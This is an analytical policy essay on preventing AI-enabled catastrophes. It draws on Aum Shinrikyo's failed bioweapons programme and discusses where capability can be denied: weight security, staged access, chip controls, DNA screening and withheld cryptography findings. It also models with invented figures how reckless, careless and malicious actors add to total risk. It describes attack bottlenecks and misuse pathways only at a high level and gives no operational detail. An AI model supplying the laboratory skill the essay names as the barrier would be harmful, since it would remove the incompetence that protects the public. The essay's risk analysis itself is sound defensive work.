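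Bleek draws on a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed cult members, some of them on death row. The biological programme failed for so many reasons that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it. The cult was impatient and careless about technical problems. It also lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can seldom get from a book. At the study's launch, described in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

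Bleek finds that biological terrorism is harder than many people assume, but that much of Aum's trouble came from its own bungling and another group might be more competent. He also warns against generalising from a single, very strange case.

Aum is good evidence that a lack of capability held back at least one group that wanted mass death. The general absence of mass-casualty attacks is weaker evidence, because it could mean either that terrorists lacked the skill or that very few of them tried. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists had predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum was active, no attack on the scale they feared had occurred.

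Whether AI removes the bottleneck depends on what attackers lack. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Explanations from an AI would add little there, because the nuclear material is much harder to get than the design. In biology, technique is a bigger obstacle, and there is some evidence that AI models answer questions about laboratory technique better than experts do. Answering those questions isn't the same as being able to do the work by hand. But the more of that skill an AI can teach or automate, the less the kind of incompetence that defeated Aum will protect the public.

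The cult also responded to the risk of discovery. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. It avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase. Its members expected to survive the apocalypse and did not want the police to stop them first. A control can therefore work on people who do not fear prison if it makes them expect to fail.

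### Where to deny capability

An attacker who wants to use AI needs a model, hardware to run it on and, for most weapons, physical materials. The table lists the main points at which developers, suppliers and governments can deny an attacker these things.

| Point of denial | What it can stop | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Theft of a model by outsiders or staff | The developer and its employees |
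| Restricted or staged access | Misuse of a model that runs on the developer's own computers | Customers with legitimate needs, such as biologists |
| Withholding open weights | Unsupervised use of a new capability | Independent researchers and small companies |
| Controls on chips and computing power | Training powerful models, or running many copies | Chipmakers, cloud companies and buyers in restricted countries |
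| Customer checks | Anonymous purchases of risky services and materials | Suppliers, and customers who give up time and privacy |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Supply of dangerous genetic material | DNA suppliers and laboratories that study disease |

Someone who steals a model's weights, or trained parameters, can run the model without its developer being able to monitor its use or refuse requests, so every control on access depends on keeping the weights secure. Weights can also leak without a break-in. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Competitors can also train their own models on another model's answers, without having its weights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports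 that the three American companies are sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who do this.

With staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access as it learns how people use it. The developer can also refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Rescorla considers such guardrails "modestly effective" for models that run on the developer's computers. They also hinder legitimate work. A model that can't answer questions about virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to medical students and vaccine researchers. Developers can reduce this burden by verifying the identity of professional users and refusing fewer of their requests, although vetting takes time and favours people at well-known institutions.

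Releasing open weights is the hardest of these decisions to correct, because nobody can recall the copies. It also has real benefits, and Bernardi and colleagues list faster innovation, outside scrutiny of models and less concentration of power in a few companies. A developer should compare the new model with those that people can already download, because withholding it protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is available. Withholding it could matter a great deal if it would be the first model to give amateurs serious help with a biological weapon.

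Controls on computing power work best against large projects. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide while in use. The United States first restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, and the smallest models run on a laptop. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a lone attacker with a model that someone else has trained.

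Customer checks are useful at several of these points. A cloud company can confirm who is renting a large amount of computing power, and a laboratory supplier can confirm that a buyer has a laboratory and a reason for the order. Bostrom also suggests background checks on people who work in certain biological laboratories. Aum's reluctance to leave a trail suggests that such checks can deter even a determined group. They can also alert the police to a suspicious order.

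Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. In 2009, several of them founded a consortium whose members commit to screening. Requiring all suppliers to screen would stop those that skip it from undercutting careful ones. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, rather than let anyone buy a machine that makes it.

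Unlike controls on AI, controls on materials work whichever model the attacker used, including one with no safeguards. For this reason Rescorla expects most of the defence against AI-assisted weapons to happen in the physical world. But controls on materials protect only against weapons that need something scarce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Keeping those materials from people would have meant dismantling modern life.

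### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Developers can also withhold a discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

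Anthropic had published similar research less than five months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication let other cryptographers learn from the work without exposing anybody's data. The weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the methods could help an attacker before defenders have replaced that cryptography.

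Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of Szilard's dilemma. They wanted everyone to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and few organisations would hurry without being told why. But attackers also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and which standards are unaffected, but withheld how the attacks work.

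Anthropic and OpenAI did not expect secrecy to last. They noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) reports that the work had previously been several years away. The decision to keep the findings secret burdens independent cryptographers, who can't check them, and every organisation that now has to replace its systems sooner than planned.

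### Why states are different

A state can often build what others refuse to sell it. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb four years after the Second World War ended. Spies helped, but better secrecy would have delayed the bomb by no more than a year or two. Controls have lasted longer where they covered materials as well as knowledge. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are difficult and expensive to make, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

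Advanced chips resemble uranium in this respect, because making them takes rare equipment and long experience. Export controls can delay a state's most ambitious AI projects and limit how many copies of a model it can run. But they also give that state a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, so the delay may shrink as that industry grows.

Warnings about a dangerous technology can lead governments to build it, as they led some founders of AI companies to do. After Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, the United States eventually started a project to build them.

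Deterrence works better on states than on the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves, because governments have cities to protect and leaders who want to stay alive. Bernardi and colleagues observe that small non-state groups may be more willing to attack power grids and hospitals with AI because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. Deterrence also requires that the victim can identify the attacker and can still strike back after the attack.

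Bostrom shows how technology could remove the second condition. In the Cold War, each superpower hid nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If a new technology had made the submarines easy to find, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have had reason to fear waiting, even if neither wanted mass death for its own sake. Policy towards states should therefore protect each side's ability to retaliate and help them reassure each other. Because so few states are involved, better relations between even two of them can reduce the danger far more than halving the number of would-be terrorists.

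States and other attackers aren't always separate. A state can arm a terrorist group, and Critch and Tsimerman would class the resulting deaths under the state if the intent to kill was the state's. Screening the group's purchases would do little if a government laboratory supplied everything the group needed. The threat of retaliation would have to extend to the government supporting the group.

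### How much time denial buys

The main objection to denial is that it only delays dangerous people from getting the capability. Training costs fall as chips and methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that took $100 million to train today would take $1 million in four years. A government would then have to supervise many small developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

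Someone who waits for an open-weight model doesn't have to pay for training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a set of cybersecurity tests, performs as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that estimate in October.

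These figures measure performance on tests, and a model that matches another on average may still lag behind in the ability that matters to an attacker. They also cover only released models, while Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased ones, which may be further ahead. But the companies made the discoveries "in recent months", so part of the lag has already passed. If an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses six or seven months after the announcement, that would be in June or July 2027. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own cryptography by the end of June. Most hospitals, banks and government offices have less money and expertise for the job, and many will probably take longer.

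Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is already impractical, a stronger claim than the objection that denial is temporary. Capable open-weight models are widely available, and a ban in one country would not remove copies elsewhere. Rescorla would focus on the harm people do with models rather than the models themselves.

This argument is strong for hacking, where open-weight models can already find and exploit flaws in software. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, since nobody can download those models yet. It also concerns sophisticated users. Aum was rich and determined but not skilled, and many members of the apocalyptic residual would have neither money nor skill. A guardrail that an expert could defeat may still stop most of them. Rescorla's argument shows that controls on models are not enough against the most capable attackers,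 which is a good reason to add other defences while keeping the controls.

### Using the time

Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on AI will become less effective and propose that society adapt to the capabilities those controls fail to contain. They divide adaptation into avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt; defence, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage when it does succeed. Against a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid, avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence could include AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in the grid's software. Remedy could include backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

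The same approach suits an engineered epidemic. Early detection of an outbreak, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would reduce deaths, whichever model the attacker had used. They would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. Bostrom similarly wants governments and researchers to speed up protective technologies, such as better outbreak monitoring, and to slow down dangerous ones.

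Denial and adaptation work better together than separately. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open-weight model matches it seven months later, and defenders need twelve months to protect the systems at risk. If defenders start when the closed model is released, the systems are exposed for five months. If the developer warns them three months before release, the exposure falls to two months. With no warning and no delay between the closed and open models, it would be twelve. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer that withholds a capability should also tell the people who have to defend against it.

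Early access to an AI model can give defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers use the same model to look for them. Mozilla had access to Anthropic's Mythos before the public did and, according to Rescorla, reported that the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Most organisations don't get early access. Rescorla expects attackers to outpace defenders for some time, because it takes longer to repair software everywhere than to find one flaw and exploit it.

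In August 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter calling for urgent work on cyber defence. They predicted more frequent and complex attacks in the coming months, but thought that decisive use of the "defenders' window" could make the digital world much more secure (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The signatories are also building the models that will close this window, so they should pay for a good part of the defence. Many critical systems and widely used open-source programs have very small security budgets.

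Adaptation also has limits, because some weapons might remain much easier to use than to defend against, however long the defenders had. For that case, Bostrom considers extremely effective preventive policing. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when someone appears to be preparing a mass killing. He presents this as a way to stabilise a world with such a weapon and deliberately says little about the drawbacks. The main drawback is that it burdens everybody to stop a few people. It would also give a government the means to control its population indefinitely, and Torres counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Measures such as DNA screening burden far fewer people, so a government should exhaust those first.

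### Signs that denial is failing

A year without an attack doesn't show that the controls work, because the attackers may have been few, incompetent or still preparing. The people who run the controls therefore have to test them and look for smaller failures.

The clearest sign that model weights have leaked is a copy running where it should not be. Earlier warning signs include large, unexplained data transfers and employees with more access than their work requires. To test access restrictions, a developer can pay outside experts to try to get dangerous help from its model and count how often they succeed. If the testers get through while honest biologists complain about refusals, the restrictions are stopping the wrong people. A regulator can similarly test DNA suppliers by placing harmless orders that should raise an alarm and checking whether anyone responds.

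Defences need to be ready before a freely available open-weight model first passes a danger threshold, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. If they are not, either denying access gave defenders too little time or they wasted it. The lag between leading models and open-weight ones can also shrink while defences are being built, so a plan that assumes seven months needs revision if open-weight models start to catch up in three.

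Failed attacks deserve as much attention as successful ones. In 1993, people living near one of Aum's buildings complained to the police about a foul smell and a strange substance falling around them. Officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the Tokyo underground two years later.

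## Dividing effort among the remedies

An official who spends the day testing samples from a suspicious building can't spend it auditing an AI company or briefing a start-up. How a government should divide its effort depends on how many actors of each kind there are, how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe, and how much a remedy would change either number.

### How small risks add up

The chance of a catastrophe grows with the number of actors, as the chance of a harmful release did in the earlier example of the five companies. If n actors behave independently and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

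1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy everything. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of doing so by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Torres concludes that error could become a greater threat than terror once dangerous technology is widely accessible.

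*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the formula over time by multiplying the exponent by the number of years. Sotos estimated that about 180,000 people could exploit some future genetic technique for ending civilisation, based on the number of scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it, civilisation would have a median lifespan of 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). If only 2,755 entities could afford the work, the median would be 251 years at the same chance per actor.

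The figure of one in a million is a guess, and in the model the weapon always works. The model also uses a single probability for every cause, from hatred to incompetence. But Sotos notes that one can divide the population into groups, each with its own size and probability, which makes it possible to compare remedies.

### An invented portfolio

Suppose a country faces the following actors in a given year. All the figures are invented.

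| Kind of actor | Number | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless developers | 4 | 2% | 7.8% |
| Careless developers | 40 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Malicious people with access to a dangerous model | 1,000 | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| All of them | 1,044 | | 13.1% |

The government can afford to do one of three things: halve the chance that each reckless developer causes a catastrophe, do the same for each careless developer, or halve the number of malicious people with access. The middle column below shows that it should start with the reckless developers. The last column shows the results if one of the developers has just released an open-weight model and 50,000 malicious people now have access.

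| What the government does | Total risk with 1,000 malicious people | Total risk with 50,000 malicious people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1% | 67% |
| Halves the reckless developers' rate | 9.5% | 66% |
| Halves the careless developers' rate | 11.4% | 67% |
| Halves malicious access | 12.3% | 46% |

After the release, the choice that was best is now second worst, and the one that was worst is now best by a wide margin. Nobody's intentions have changed, and the typical malicious person is no more capable than before.

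A quick way to rank the groups is to multiply the number of actors in each by the chance per actor. This gives 0.08 for the reckless, 0.04 for the careless and 0.02 for the malicious, but the figure for the malicious rises to 1 after the release. Denying access becomes the best choice once about 4,000 malicious people have access, so a much smaller release would also have reversed the ranking.

*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, an online catalogue of possible culprits, goes further and argues that once dangerous technology has spread, only the number of people who have it will matter, whatever their motives. This is nearly true of the last column but false of the middle one, where four companies are more dangerous than a thousand people who want to do harm.

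### What the ranking depends on

The calculation treats the actors as independent. If all four reckless developers relied on the same flawed safeguard, they might all fail in the same year or not at all. Their combined risk would then be 2 per cent instead of 7.8, and the government should start with the careless developers. The formula also leaves out the ways actors can make one another more dangerous.

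Nobody knows the real probabilities either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5 per cent, but the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Experts who disagree that much about the total can hardly know how much of it comes from each kind of actor. In the portfolio, a malicious rate of 0.02 per cent instead of 0.002 would raise that group's risk from 2 to 18 per cent and put it at the top of the list before any release.

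An average also does not show how risk is distributed among individuals. Sotos points out that a single capable actor who is certain to act makes the disaster certain. If one of the 50,000 malicious people would definitely cause a catastrophe and the others never would, the average rate would still be 0.002 per cent, but the group's risk would be 100 per cent instead of 63. Halving access at random would then leave a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and finding that one person would be far better. This is a reason to fund intelligence work as well as controls on access.

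The table is also based on the assumption that each halving costs the same. Suppose that halving the careless developers' rate takes $10 million of briefings and free tools, while halving the reckless developers' rate takes $100 million of inspections and lawsuits. Spending $10 million on the careless buys a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. Spending it on the reckless buys less than 0.4 points, assuming a tenth of the programme achieves a tenth of the result. So the government should begin with the careless, even though they are the smaller danger. A second $10 million would halve their rate again but save only 0.9 points, and a third would save less than 0.5. A fourth would save about 0.2, so that money would do more good spent on the reckless.

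In general, the best way to divide a budget is to spend each additional sum where it reduces the total risk most, and to move on when the returns fall. This differs from giving each kind of actor a share in proportion to the danger it poses. Some remedies also achieve nothing until they are complete. For example, half the money for a common rule might buy a rule that covers half the developers, and the others would then race ahead.

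Finally, the portfolio treats all catastrophes as equally bad. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists attacks on infrastructure, power grid failures, engineered pathogens and military escalation as examples of AI catastrophes, and notes that each may have its own distribution of losses, whose basic properties are unknown. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible may well do more damage than a company that has an accident. If the average malicious catastrophe were five times as bad as the average reckless one, halving malicious access would prevent slightly more expected harm than halving the reckless rate, even with only 1,000 malicious people.

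### What 272 experts thought was worst

Experts' estimates are a poor substitute for measured rates but better than invented ones. The most detailed set comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the Delphi method. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts rated the risks anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

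Two of the 24 risks roughly correspond to recklessness and malice. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states in an AI race release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is the risk that people use AI to build or use weapons, including digital ones.

| | Competitive dynamics | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continues | 16.6% | 21.0% |
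| The same, with pragmatic and cost-effective mitigation | 7% | 12% |

The experts therefore rated the two as equally severe on average. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a higher chance of catastrophe, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition). The only other risk with a severity of 3.49 was AI systems having dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through malice or by accident.

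The experts expected mitigation to remove more than half of the catastrophic risk from competition, but less than half of the risk from weapons. This difference isn't enough reason to start with reckless actors, because the survey didn't specify any mitigations and each expert may have imagined different ones. The survey also had no questions about what the mitigations would cost or how well they would work, so nobody can use the ratings alone to divide a budget.

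The categories are also broader than the kinds of actor. States that race each other count under competition, and both a government's weapons programme and a lone attacker count under weapons. Carelessness has no category of its own. If a company rushes out a model and a terrorist uses it to make a virus, an expert could reasonably count the deaths under competition or weapons.

A "catastrophic" outcome in this study could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, far less than the $10 trillion catastrophe in the running example. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, according to the study. The study's panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts.

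The definition of a catastrophe may affect the ranking as well as the percentages, because it is easier to imagine a terrorist killing a million people than killing everyone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked AI models for the main cause of existential risk, and 88 per cent of the answers named loss of control over AI, 10 per cent named the AI race, and almost none named malicious use. The models learned from much the same writings about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence. Loss of control also doesn't identify a kind of actor, since the developer that lost control could have been careless or reckless.

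### Lone fanatics and agents of doom

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, thinks the main culprits are a small number of rich, secretive and powerful organisations, which he calls "agents of doom", and that people searching for fanatics are looking for danger in the wrong place. In an interview carried by the Burlington Gazette, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, and says that "this is not about all of humanity creating these threats". CSER quotes him as saying that "secretive, unchecked, power" is what links nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies.

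Part of Kemp's argument is that many people may hate the world, but few organisations can do it serious damage. Jehn (2025), in *The People's History of Collapse*, a summary of Kemp's work, finds this hopeful because very few key players would have to change. Two countries control almost all nuclear weapons, and only a few companies have any chance of building general AI.

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) describes building controllable AI systems as useful but short-termist. Diplomacy in the 1980s helped reduce nuclear stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but it did not remove whatever causes states to compete for weapons, and states are now starting new arms races over algorithms and drones. A government that makes this year's models safe may face the same problem with the next technology.

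A simple model of biological attacks supports the argument about capability, but only for attacks that take many steps. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Powerful actors are rare but more likely to succeed at each step. The culprit in a long chain is therefore probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits when the chain is short.

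Suppose one government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, 10,000 amateurs have a 10 per cent chance each, and all of them try. With ten steps, the government has a 35 per cent chance of success, and the chance that any amateur succeeds is about one in a million. With three steps, the government's chance rises to 73 per cent, but at least one amateur is almost certain to succeed. An AI that does seven of the ten steps for its user would therefore make the amateurs the greater danger. A control such as DNA screening has the opposite effect because it adds a step.

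Disagreements about Kemp's argument are often about how far AI will shorten the chain. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an online essay, predicts that most of the risk will come from the many people and groups who would try to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. It therefore recommends DNA screening, better safeguards on AI that can help with biology, and more money for intelligence services. But Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think that AI companies already focus too much on the "lone wolf" with a virus and warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

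For now, Kemp's view fits building frontier models better than using them. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, but anyone can copy an open-weight one. His remedy is also hard to apply to next year's budget, because nobody knows how to end arms races by then. Jehn suggests redistributing wealth, breaking up monopolies of power and making institutions more democratic. These measures could have opposite effects on AI risk. If a government split each of the four reckless developers in two and all eight were as reckless as before, the total risk in the portfolio would rise from 13.1 to about 20 per cent. If workers or citizens gained control of the four developers and made them more careful, the total risk would fall.

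In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) proposes combining the two views. Torres still thinks it useful to study people who would destroy the world if they could, and now sorts them by aim: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a global war, or causing extinction. But Torres also asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, which points to the institutions Kemp describes. A society that wants to survive the century has to deal with both these people and these institutions.

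The two views are compatible in this portfolio, because terrorists can cause the catastrophe but a company's release determines whether 1,000 or 50,000 of them have the means. Preventing that release keeps the total risk at 13 per cent instead of 67, while halving the rate at which reckless developers cause catastrophes themselves lowers it by less than 4 percentage points. So the strongest reason to restrain a powerful institution may be that it can give other people the means to cause a catastrophe.

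### How one kind of actor makes another more dangerous

The 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests several such links: competition can weaken safeguards, failures inside an organisation can give more people access, and a malicious person may use an AI system that acts on its own. The paper doesn't estimate how strong these links are, but invented figures can show why they matter for a budget.

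A careless developer may not expect anyone to steal its model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a thief takes a model from one of the 40 careless developers and passes it to enough people to raise malicious access to 50,000. The total risk then rises from 13.1 to 15.8 per cent. Preventing the theft would cut the risk by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points from halving the developers' own accidents. A regulator that considered only those accidents would spend too little on the developers' security.

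A reckless release does the same damage as a theft, and the damage lasts because nobody can recall the copies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that preventing misuse for some years doesn't rule it out later, when the technology, the institutions or the people have changed. An open-weight model that is harmless today might become dangerous when someone combines it with better laboratory equipment.

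Developers also affect one another. Suppose one of the four reckless developers drops a safeguard and its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 2 to 3 per cent. If the others don't react, the total risk rises by 0.9 percentage points, to 14.0 per cent. If the other three do the same to keep up, it rises by 3.5 points, to 16.6 per cent, and most of that increase comes from the imitation. OpenAI's policy of April 2025, described earlier, allows this kind of imitation.

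Competition can weaken regulators too. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study warns that these two groups may fail together. In a race, developers that take precautions are at a disadvantage and are tempted to press the government for weaker rules, so the government is least likely to step in when developers most need it to.

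Fear of malicious actors can also make others reckless. A company or government that fears a hostile state will get powerful AI first has a reason to drop its own safeguards, even if the hostile state is far behind. If a malicious actor then steals the resulting model, the rush to build it will have helped arm the kind of actor the developer feared.

It is usually best to break such a chain where the fewest people have to cooperate. A government can inspect four developers before a release much more easily than it can find 50,000 people afterwards. Once a dangerous model is public, it is too late for that, and effort should move to controls on materials, medical preparation and other defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

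### When a remedy meets the wrong actor

A remedy that suits one kind of actor can be useless or harmful when someone applies it to another.

| Remedy | Careless developer | Reckless developer | Malicious actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the danger | Helps if the safeguard is cheap enough | Wastes time while the developer carries on | Shows the attacker what is possible |
| Cheaper safety and common rules | Leaves good tools unused, or produces paperwork without understanding | Helps if the rules bind rivals and the penalties are large enough | Fails, and can give the attacker a more obedient tool |
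| Denial of capability | Keeps the developer ignorant if it includes secrecy about the danger | Slows the developer, but may push it to build its own version | Helps until the capability spreads |

Secrecy causes the hardest conflict. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) says that biological information is increasingly a greater security concern than biological materials, and that existing security methods suit it poorly. It recommends trying to foresee the danger before the research begins. That avoids some of the conflict, because nobody has to suppress a result that a laboratory decided not to produce. Foresight doesn't help with a danger that developers have already built into their models without noticing.

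Suppose researchers discover that a common way of training AI also teaches it to design dangerous viruses. If they keep quiet, the 40 careless developers will go on using the method. If they publish everything, the warning might halve the careless developers' rate, but the details might help malicious people. In the portfolio with 1,000 malicious people, publication lowers the total risk only if it gives access to fewer than about 1,000 additional malicious people. The researchers might do better to write privately to the 40 developers, naming the training method and the remedy but leaving out how to make the viruses. That might bring most of the benefit of publication with little of the danger.

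But a private warning reaches only the developers the researchers know about. When there are too many to contact, the researchers could announce that the method is dangerous and offer the details to people whose identity they have checked. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to this with their cryptography findings.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that alignment alone doesn't prevent misuse, because an AI that reliably follows human intentions can also follow a murderer's intentions. A government that paid only for research on obedience might reduce accidents at reckless companies but also give malicious users better assistants. It should also pay for research on refusing dangerous requests and on protecting models from theft.

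Denial can backfire when used against a reckless developer. Suppose a company would be content to rent a rival's powerful model, but a government forbids it. The company may then train its own, which adds another developer to the race. Denial is safer when it covers something a developer can't easily replace, such as a licence to sell in a large market.

The least harmful mistake is usually to treat a careless developer as reckless. A well-designed rule makes the developer run the tests it would have run if it had known about the danger. This takes money and goodwill, and the developer may stop telling the regulator about its problems. The worst mistake is to give a malicious actor the full technical briefing meant for a careless one, because nobody can take the information back.

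### Acting before the kind is clear

Someone who doesn't know which kind of actor they face should prefer a measure that works on at least two kinds and does little harm if the actor turns out to be the third.

Dividing effort among the remedies can be a good policy even if a more specialised measure looks slightly better. Suppose the government can either halve the reckless developers' rate or cut that rate, the careless developers' rate and malicious access by a quarter each. If 1,000 malicious people have access, the specialised measure leaves a total risk of 9.5 per cent and the broad one leaves 10.0. If 50,000 do, the specialised measure leaves 66 per cent and the broad one 57. A government that is unsure of the number and chooses the broad measure accepts half a percentage point more risk in the first case in exchange for about 9 points less in the second.

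A rule requiring strong security for model weights addresses all three kinds of actor. It stops a careless developer from overlooking the risk of theft, makes a reckless one pay for protection it would rather skip, and keeps thieves from getting the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly observes that protections on the model itself, such as securing its weights and filtering its answers, can reduce many risks at once. Security does not, however, stop a developer from choosing to publish its weights.

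Independent testing before release helps with all three kinds of actor if the testers can stop the release. A careless developer learns about risks it missed, a reckless developer can't ignore the results, and malicious users never get a model that is blocked. To address accidents during training, the government also needs rules for sealed test environments. These rules protect against developers that forget to check for outside connections and those that don't bother to.

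Incident reports can also help with two kinds of actor, the careless and the reckless. If a regulator receives reports promptly and shares a version without attack instructions, careless developers learn where to look for similar problems. If a developer has an accident it was already warned about, the regulator can ask why, and the answer may show that the developer is reckless.

A specialised remedy is still better when the evidence is clear and the remedy is easy to carry out. If a developer has left a test machine connected to the internet, someone should tell the developer immediately. The developer will probably close the connection within minutes, while a new rule about connections could take a year.

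Suppose a regulator hears that an unknown company will publish an open-weight model next week that may help people to make viruses. The regulator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company is careless, a 35 per cent chance that it is reckless and a 5 per cent chance that its owners want an epidemic. A detailed briefing would suit a careless company but could help a malicious one. If the regulator has the power, it should first order the company to hold the release until an outsider has tested the model, and say no more about viruses than the order requires. This would delay the release of a harmless model by a few weeks. If the model is dangerous, the regulator can watch how the company reacts to the result before deciding how much to explain. It should also ask the police to look into the owners, who would still have their own copy of the model.
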